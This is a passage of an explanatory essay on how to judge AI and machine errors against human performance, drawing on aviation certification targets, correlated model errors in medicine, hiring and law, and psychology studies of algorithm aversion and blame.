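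*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent test, found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could tell which one without the answer key.

Review can work better than voting, because the reviewer sees what the first model wrote and can add what is missing. Wu and colleagues found that models reviewing another model's medical advice improved its score by 2.6 points more than models reviewing their own. Which model reviewed last mattered more than the mix of models, and a weak final reviewer could make the advice worse.

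### One model in many hospitals

Suppose 10,000 people a year develop a serious illness that takes ten equally common forms. Doctors miss 10% of the patients, more or less at random. A model always recognises nine of the forms and never the tenth. The doctors and the model each miss 1,000 patients.

If the 1,000 missed patients all go to another hospital for a second opinion, and the doctors there err independently, they diagnose 900 and miss 100. If the second hospital uses the same model as the first, all 1,000 remain undiagnosed. A patient who then asks a chatbot built on that model gets the same answer a third time. Real doctors share more errors than this, and real models are less consistent, so the actual gap would be smaller.

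Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview from any employer. If the employers had chosen at random, only 0.3% would have got none ($0.75^{20}$). Part of the difference is legitimate, since any competent employer would have turned down the applicants who suited the job badly. There would be no such justification for every hospital sending the same sick patient home.

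American medicine already relies heavily on a few products. Wu and colleagues cite an industry estimate that more than 100 million Americans received care in 2025 from a physician who had used one of the specialised AI tools. If a developer learns that its model misses one form of a disease, it can correct the model for every hospital at once, which nobody can do for doctors. But if the 1,000 missed patients in the example above are spread equally across 500 hospitals, each hospital has two a year, too few to notice a pattern. To find it, somebody would have to collect missed diagnoses from all the hospitals and record which model each was using at the time.

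## Aviation: a fixed target instead of a human yardstick

Anyone who compares a robotaxi or a diagnostic system with people first has to choose which people. Aircraft regulators avoid that choice by setting a fixed target when they approve equipment. A company with a new fuel pump or autopilot has to show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which means a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. It doesn't have to show that the equipment errs less often than a pilot.

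### How regulators arrived at one in a billion

The limit depends on how bad the failure would be. The table follows *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on large aeroplanes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
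| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The worst failures have to be a million times rarer than the mildest. The scale that made the clerks Ann and Ben look almost equally safe used a factor of only four.

British regulators began the calculation in the 1960s, for the supersonic airliner Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every possible hazard to check this proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

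$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

The JAA's *AMJ 25.1309*, older guidance from Europe's aviation authorities, describes the hundred as an arbitrary assumption. The one in a million came from the accident record of the time, and human error was behind many of those accidents. So the target does include a human baseline, though a rather old one. The FAA has kept the numbers because aircraft designed to meet them and the other rules have been acceptably safe in service.

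The FAA also warns that the numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and an example shows why. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years fly 75 million hours. One type of failure exactly at the limit has about a 7% chance of ever happening in that fleet. With a hundred such types, all at the limit, the fleet could expect seven or eight catastrophes.

### Backups that fail together

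With rare exceptions, regulators also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure seems. Designers therefore rely on backups. For example, an aircraft might have two hydraulic systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and be able to fly safely with either one.

- If the failures are independent and both systems are working at the start of an hour, the chance of losing both during it is one in 10 billion, well within the limit.
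- If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both systems, such as a burst tyre that cuts two pipes, the chance is one in 10 million, a hundred times too high.
- If the backup can fail unnoticed and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, there may be a 1% chance that it has already failed when the main system does. That also gives one in 10 million.

The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for shared causes of failure. These produce correlated errors like those in the medical examples, but aircraft makers have to search for them before anyone flies. If a hidden failure would mean that one more failure could be catastrophic, the chance that the hidden failure is present should not exceed one in a thousand.

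### Why pilot error is not the bar for equipment

Pilots make mistakes far more often than once in a billion hours. Holding a pump to that stricter standard still makes sense because the pump doesn't replace the pilot. Passengers are exposed to both the pilot's mistakes and the pump's failures, so the risks add up. On the 1960s figures, causes other than aircraft systems accounted for 0.9 severe accidents per million hours. If regulators had let systems cause as many accidents as everything else combined, the total would have risen from 1 to 1.8 per million hours.

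The FAA also doesn't think anyone can yet calculate how often crews will err, so equipment has no human error rate to match. A manufacturer may count on the crew to deal with a failure, but only if the response takes no exceptional skill or strength and the crew can still do their other safety tasks. Designers must also allow for the crew's limitations and errors, and *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes a structured way to do so.

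Boeing relied too heavily on pilots when it designed the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a single faulty sensor led software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. Congress then told the FAA to emphasise documenting failure modes and pilots' response times more, and the FAA did so in the 2024 guidance.

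### How airlines catch human error

Airlines don't rely on one pilot's unaided ability either. American military pilots adopted checklists after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its very experienced crew had taken off with the controls locked. Checklists work well against this kind of mistake, where people know what to do but forget to do it.

A second pilot can catch mistakes that no checklist covers, if the first one listens. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain started his take-off while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear, but the captain dismissed the question, and the collision killed 583 people. Airlines have since trained junior crew to challenge captains, and captains to take those challenges seriously.

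Flight crews use simulators to practise emergencies that most of them will never face in the air, such as an engine failure just after take-off. KataGo, by contrast, got almost no practice with rings of stones when it trained by playing against itself.

Incident reporting spreads what one crew learns to all the others. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. They told their airline, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such incidents from every airline, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who report their own unintentional violations.

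### Flights with fewer pilots

Aviation doctors have a rule of thumb that shows how much the second pilot contributes. They commonly accept a 1% chance a year that a pilot will suddenly become incapacitated, which is roughly one in a million per hour. About a tenth of flying time falls in phases such as take-off and landing, when a collapse could quickly cause a crash. If the other pilot fails to take over safely one time in a hundred, the chance of a crash is

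$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 10^{-9}$$

per hour. Without another pilot the last factor disappears, and a collapse in mid-flight becomes dangerous too, so the figure goes back to about one in a million unless the aircraft can land itself.

Manufacturers and airlines have been interested in flying with fewer pilots. One proposal would leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, and a more ambitious one would have only one pilot on board. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to assess both. The *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that with current cockpits an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (quoted in AIN, *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research*, 2025).

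AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that researchers did not find a way to use today's technology to make up for incapacity, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking. The headline is stronger than the finding, because the study did not show that single-pilot flights would be more dangerous. It left the burden of proof with those who want the change. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further and argues that automation can add safety for two pilots but cannot make up for a missing one, though its members' jobs depend on the answer.

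This study did use a human yardstick, the safety of today's two-pilot crews. EASA had little alternative, since nobody has a reliable figure for how often crews err. Before it reconsiders single-pilot operations, it wants cockpits with systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Engineers would probably use machine learning for some of these jobs, such as using a camera to detect that a pilot is dozing off. They would then have to show that the learned system was reliable enough.

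### A million years of testing

They could not do it by testing alone. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, between failures. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years to see one fail.

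Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, programmers removed six faults from a program, and its chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one would take some 340,000 years of testing to find. Running several separately written programs and taking a vote among their outputs would help if their errors were independent, but nobody can confirm that by experiment at such low failure rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that scientific evidence can support only fairly modest claims of reliability.

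Regulators deal with this by judging how a company developed its software. Engineers trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests, with more checks where a failure would do more harm. This gives reason to think the engineers have found the serious mistakes, and decades of airline service have mostly supported that. It still doesn't prove that the software meets the one-in-a-billion target.

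Machine learning undermines the method because the behaviour comes from data. In an ordinary program, an engineer can point to the line that sounds a warning below 500 feet and check it against a requirement. That check isn't possible for a neural network that distinguishes runways from roads, because nobody can identify which of its numbers produce that behaviour.

### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

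European regulators have gone furthest in replacing what is lost. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, distinguishes systems that only process information (Level 0), assist people (Level 1), act automatically under human oversight (Level 2), or work with little or no real-time human involvement (Level 3). It wants evidence that the training data are representative, that the system is robust within a declared range of conditions, and that somebody will monitor it in service. It also states that "Introduction of AI technology cannot lower safety expectations."

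In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for Levels 1 and 2, covering systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt these to each branch of aviation. In June 2026 it released draft guidance that extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as KataGo did (EASA, 2026). These are proposals, but by 2023 EASA was already applying earlier versions to individual projects through special conditions.

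EASA also notes that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little. The clinical officers in Kenya did both. But a tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently checks its output.

In the United States, the FAA applies its general rule to any equipment installed on an aircraft, so a learned system that could destroy the aircraft has to meet the same limit as any other equipment that could. In a 2024 roadmap, the agency proposed starting with lower-risk uses and treating systems that have finished learning separately from those that keep learning in service. Britain's Military Aviation Authority expects serious difficulty with the second kind, and its *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) suggests using conventional software to keep a learned system within safe limits.

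Suppose a learned system that locates the runway is dangerously wrong on one landing in 10,000, and a simple program that compares its answer with satellite navigation misses one in 100,000 of those errors. The chance of an undetected error is then one in a billion per landing, and most of what engineers must prove concerns the simple program, which they can check in the usual way. But if one in a thousand of the errors comes from a faulty airport map that both programs use, the simple program will miss those errors, and the chance is at least one in 10 million.

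### Keeping out a safer system

A fixed target could exclude a machine that is safer than the people it would replace. Suppose crew errors cause one fatal accident per 10 million hours, and an automatic pilot would cause one per 50 million. If airlines fly 100 million hours a year, the automatic pilot would cut these accidents from ten a year to two. Yet if its errors count as a single kind of failure, its accident rate would be 20 times the limit. The argument about the pump doesn't apply here, because this machine's errors would replace the pilots' errors rather than add to them.

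By the same arithmetic as for road deaths, it would take about 150 million hours without a fatal accident to be 95% confident that the machine was that good. That is a strong reason to distrust the claim, but it doesn't justify the target, which would exclude the machine even if the evidence were perfect. For a machine that takes over the pilots' whole job, I think regulators would do better to compare the new way of flying with the current one, as the reduced-crew study did. But the case for early deployment is weaker than on the roads, because there are far fewer deaths to prevent and so airline passengers would lose less from a cautious regulator.

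Fixed standards can also be too easy to meet. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure the reliability of some software, and that a company that only follows a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce risk further.

The rules already allow some imperfect machines that add protection. If a cargo hold's fire-suppression system has no backup, the FAA treats losing the system as a major failure, with a limit of about one in 100,000 per hour, because the loss matters only if there is also a fire. Since 2020 the agency has also approved systems that automatically land some small aircraft when the pilot collapses. Even if such a system failed in one emergency in a hundred, the passengers would be far better off than with nobody able to fly. The system could do much more harm by taking control from a healthy pilot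 at the wrong moment, and the case for a very strict limit applies to that failure.

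## How people judge the same mistake by a person and by a machine

Aircraft regulators can explain why they hold a fuel pump to a stricter limit than a pilot, but customers, patients and jurors usually judge machines without a written rule. Psychologists have tested whether people treat a machine's mistake differently from a person's, and the answer depends on what people have to decide. Many stop relying on a machine after it errs, yet in some cases they also blame it less than they would blame a person.

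### Giving up on an algorithm that errs

In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They predicted how well real students had done, as a percentile of the class, from eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some saw 15 of their own next to the true results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for the next ten students. They earned a dollar for each counted prediction that was within five percentiles of the true result.

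In five experiments with 2,367 participants, people who had seen how a model's predictions turned out chose it less often than people who hadn't. Those who saw both the model's predictions and human ones were among the least likely to choose it, even though 83% of them saw the model do better. The model was wrong by 22 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. In two of the experiments, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and there the model's errors were only about half as large as theirs.

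Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. On a scale of 1 to 5, people who had seen no results rated their confidence at 3.04 in the admissions model and 2.70 in their own predictions. Confidence in the model was 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. People who had seen their own results rated their confidence in their own predictions at 2.47, and the difference from 2.70 could be due to chance.

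In four of the five experiments, however, participants chose between the model and their own judgement. People have a lifetime of evidence about their own judgement, so forecasts for 15 business students add little to it, but those forecasts are all they know about the model. In the other experiment, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger. Confidence in the stranger was 0.32 points lower among people who had seen the stranger's results, and confidence in the model was 0.44 points lower among people who had seen the model's. Although those drops are fairly close, seeing the model's errors made people significantly less likely to choose it, while seeing the stranger's errors had no significant effect on whether they chose the stranger.

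### Later findings, including too much trust

More recent work finds a weaker and less consistent tendency. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found an average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. They also argue that the aversion is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

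MIT Sloan describes another combined analysis, of more than 160 studies, which found that people tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than a person and the task didn't call for personal treatment, such as predicting a product's sales. They avoided AI when they thought it less competent, which is sensible if they are right. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour those from humans.

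Some experiments find the opposite of algorithm aversion. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes work by Jennifer Logg and colleagues in which people were more likely to follow the same advice if it came from an algorithm. It also reports that people often expect algorithms to be nearly perfect, which may help explain why an algorithm's errors disappoint them so much.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 45.1% of a sample of the American public and 44.4% of a sample from West Point, the US military academy, failed to follow correct advice from an algorithm. The researchers caution that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the algorithm.

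People can trust a system too much and too little at the same time, as the clinical officers in Kenya seem to have done. According to *Beyond Predictions* (2025), excessive trust can make people do worse than either they or the AI would alone. Suppose a doctor is right on 80 of 100 cases and an AI on 85. Both are right on 70 cases and both are wrong on 5. Only the AI is right on 15, and only the doctor is right on the other 10. If the doctor accepts the AI's wrong advice on all 10 of those cases, and its right advice on only 5 of the 15 where it would have helped, the doctor ends up right on 75. This doctor needs a way to tell good advice from bad, which being told to trust the AI more or less would not provide.

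### How safe people want a self-driving car to be

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 4,566 Americans how safe a driver would have to be before they accepted a ride. In two national surveys and an experiment, some people answered about a self-driving car and others about a human driver for a service such as Uber. In the first survey, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the accidents average drivers have.

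The participants also rated their own driving. The median answer was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. People who rated themselves as safer drivers also wanted the car to be safer.

Most drivers can be safer than average if a few bad ones cause many of the crashes. A car that is only 10% safer than average could then be less safe than most people's own driving, and they would be right to refuse it. In the second survey, participants instead ranked themselves against other drivers, which avoids this problem because only half of all drivers can be in the safer half. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, so many participants overrated themselves.

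In the experiment, Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves in this way. This lowered the average self-rating from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the safety people demanded from human drivers, but had no detectable effect on what they demanded from self-driving cars. Across the whole experiment, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. People who rate their own driving highly therefore tend to demand more safety from self-driving cars, but the high self-rating may not be the cause.

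The experiment took place in May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car had just risen from 63% to 73%. About 37,000 people died on US roads that year, and none of the other deaths attracted nearly as much attention. Respondents were also only imagining the rides. Anecdotes suggest that real passengers relax quickly, sometimes too much.

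People may also react more strongly when something meant to protect them harms them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff in which people preferred a vaccine that fails 2% of the time to one that fails 1% of the time but has a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If that harm is as bad as the disease, then out of 10,000 people who would otherwise catch the disease, the first vaccine leaves 200 ill and the second 101.

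### Who gets the blame when both drivers fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup who could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

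When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, people blamed the backup far more than the main driver, by about 64 points in the first study. Whether the backup was a person or a machine made little difference. When the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, both had made a mistake, and people blamed the human more than the machine. The table gives this gap for cars that a person and a machine drove together, except that the first study also included cars with two human or two machine drivers.

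| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of a crash | 786 | 16.9 |
| The same, with different comparison cars | 382 | 17.5 |
| The car must hit either one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| Realistic article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Awad and colleagues count the last study as another confirmation. Its gap is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly 0.9 to 4.3), but it is small, and this study was the largest and most representative of potential jurors. The evidence for their warning that juries would go too easy on carmakers is therefore weaker than it looks from the first two rows.

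Some real cases support them. After a Tesla driver died in 2016 with Autopilot on, a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but no evidence ever supported it. After the Uber crash, the press concentrated on the distracted backup driver. Before the 1960s, American carmakers were rarely held responsible for injuries to people inside their cars, because careless drivers got the blame. Carmakers built cars that protect people in a crash only after regulation forced them to. Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the blame studies, suggests in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that self-driving cars may need similar regulation.

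### The case against a double standard

These experiments don't show that being stricter with machines is always wrong. It was a mistake for the people who turned down the admissions model, but it cost them only about 40 cents on average over ten predictions, and nobody else stood to lose. There may be better reasons for strictness when a machine's error hurts somebody else.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics demand explanations from AI that they never get from people. They cite a UK House of Lords committee that called it unacceptable to use a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in some fields, even if these were less accurate. But a loan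 officer may reject an applicant within seconds for being unshaven and then sincerely give some other reason, and nobody asks for a record of what happened in the officer's brain.

Zerilli and colleagues still want people to have a right to an explanation, because nobody can appeal a decision without knowing the reasons for it. They think a machine's explanation should be like the ones people give each other, which mention only the few considerations that mattered. For example, a loan applicant can use the fact that the bank would have approved a smaller loan. A printout of a neural network's internal numbers is no more useful to that applicant than a map of the loan officer's neurons.

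Other critics of a double standard care more about results than explanations. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, proposed in 2023 that an AI system be compared with the best available human. This makes sense in a village without a doctor, but it is less convincing when the buyer of the system also decides who is available. For example, a hospital that dismisses its night radiologist can then truthfully say that nobody better was available to read a scan at night.

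In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill accepts that AI may be as transparent as people are but denies that this is enough. The hidden parts of human decisions are similar from one person to the next, and people have had a long time to get used to them, whereas the hidden parts of AI decisions vary between systems and change quickly. A prejudiced loan officer will probably discriminate in familiar ways, but a program might discriminate in a new way and give a plausible reason that conceals it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher transparency standards for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

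Scott Hill's argument is a good reason to test AI systems more thoroughly but a weaker reason to demand more explanations, since the explanations may be part of the problem. A bank can rerun 10,000 old applications through a lending program with only the names changed and count how many decisions change. It can't do that with a loan officer, who would remember the applications or notice the test. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask for different evidence about each without being stricter with either.

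### Somebody to answer for the mistake

A driver who kills someone can lose a licence or go to prison, and can apologise to the family, but punishing a program would mean nothing. Victims of a program's errors therefore need a company or a person who has to explain what happened and pay for the damage, which is a reason for liability and a right of appeal. The inability to punish a program isn't a reason to set a lower permitted error rate, because halving the number of errors would still leave the remaining victims with nobody to answer to them.

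Liability can indirectly lower the error rate if the party that can fix the fault pays for the damage. Suppose a carmaker's software causes injuries that cost an average of $100,000 each, and a $5 million repair would prevent 100 of them a year. If the carmaker pays for all the damage, the repair saves it $10 million a year and is well worth making. If courts put 60% of the cost on the people who were supposed to be watching the software, the repair saves the carmaker only $4 million a year, and it may delay the repair.

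The blame studies suggest how a company could bring this about. In the first study, when the main driver was a machine, people gave it 68 points of blame if the backup was also a machine and 57 if the backup was a person. Part of the difference may be fair, since a company that supplies both drivers is responsible for both mistakes. But the difference also gives a company some reason to keep a human supervisor in the car even if no human could react in time.

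People can also use a machine to avoid blame. Awad and colleagues mention a suspicion that some American judges rely heavily on computed risk scores when they release defendants before trial, so that people will blame the score if a defendant commits a crime.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Pedestrians near a robotaxi, unlike its passengers, haven't agreed to the risk it poses. They haven't agreed to the risk from drunk drivers either, so their lack of consent can't by itself justify a stricter limit for machines. Lack of consent matters most when a machine makes some people worse off. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars would kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrians could fairly object that their risk had risen by half.

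This does support a lower permitted error rate, at least for accidents involving pedestrians. The city could require the cars to be no more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers are. If the cars also killed fewer pedestrians, the argument would be much weaker.

Consent is easier to get from patients. A clinic can tell them that an AI system will help decide their treatment and let them ask for a doctor instead. Disclosure is a suitable remedy here if a doctor is available.

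### One flaw in every copy

Machines that run the same software can all fail in the same way, while people's errors are usually less correlated. This doesn't necessarily change the average number of accidents. If a company has 10,000 robotaxis and each has an independent 1% chance of injuring someone in a given year, there will be about 100 injuries a year. If there is instead a 1% chance each year that a shared fault makes all 10,000 cars injure someone on the same day, the long-run average is still 100 injuries a year.

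An insurer could easily cover the independent accidents, because there would rarely be more than 130 in a year. With the shared fault, the insurer would usually collect premiums for decades without paying anything and then face 10,000 claims at once. Insurance is therefore a poor remedy for shared faults unless a government or a very large reinsurer backs it. Releasing new software in stages would help more. If the company tries an update on 100 cars for a month, a fault that shows up within that month injures about 100 people instead of 10,000.

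A flaw copied across many machines can also justify a lower permitted error rate, but only if it could cause failures in many places at once. Ten thousand injuries in one day would overwhelm hospitals, and some people would die who would have survived if the injuries had been spread out. Each injury would then do more harm on average, so a stricter limit on the fault is reasonable, as aircraft regulators set stricter limits for failures with worse effects.

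### Companies that choose their own yardstick

Companies benefit when people compare their products with poor human performance. For years, carmakers and officials promised that self-driving cars would eventually prevent 90% or more of road deaths, sometimes 94%. The 94% is the share of deaths in which human error was the immediate cause. Shariff and colleagues object that investigators tend to assume human error when they find no obvious fault in the car or the road, and that some of these crashes would have happened anyway. The promise also assumes that the cars will cause no new kinds of crash. If 20 of the 94 deaths in every 100 would have happened anyway, and the cars cause 10 new ones, the reduction is 64%.

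A regulator could respond by making every company publish its failures and mileage, and by having an outside body choose the human baseline before anyone sees the results. The choice of baseline can matter a great deal, as the two baselines for San Francisco showed. These rules would be better than a safety margin, such as requiring a company to show 30% fewer crashes in the hope that the true figure is at least 10%. A margin penalises a company that reports honestly, while a less honest one can exaggerate a little more.

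Zerilli and colleagues suggest that some resistance to automated decisions may come from professions that stand to lose work, such as accountancy. If a third party chose in advance the human baseline for judging machines, it would be harder for these professions to insist on an unrealistically good human, and harder for a company to pick an unusually bad one.
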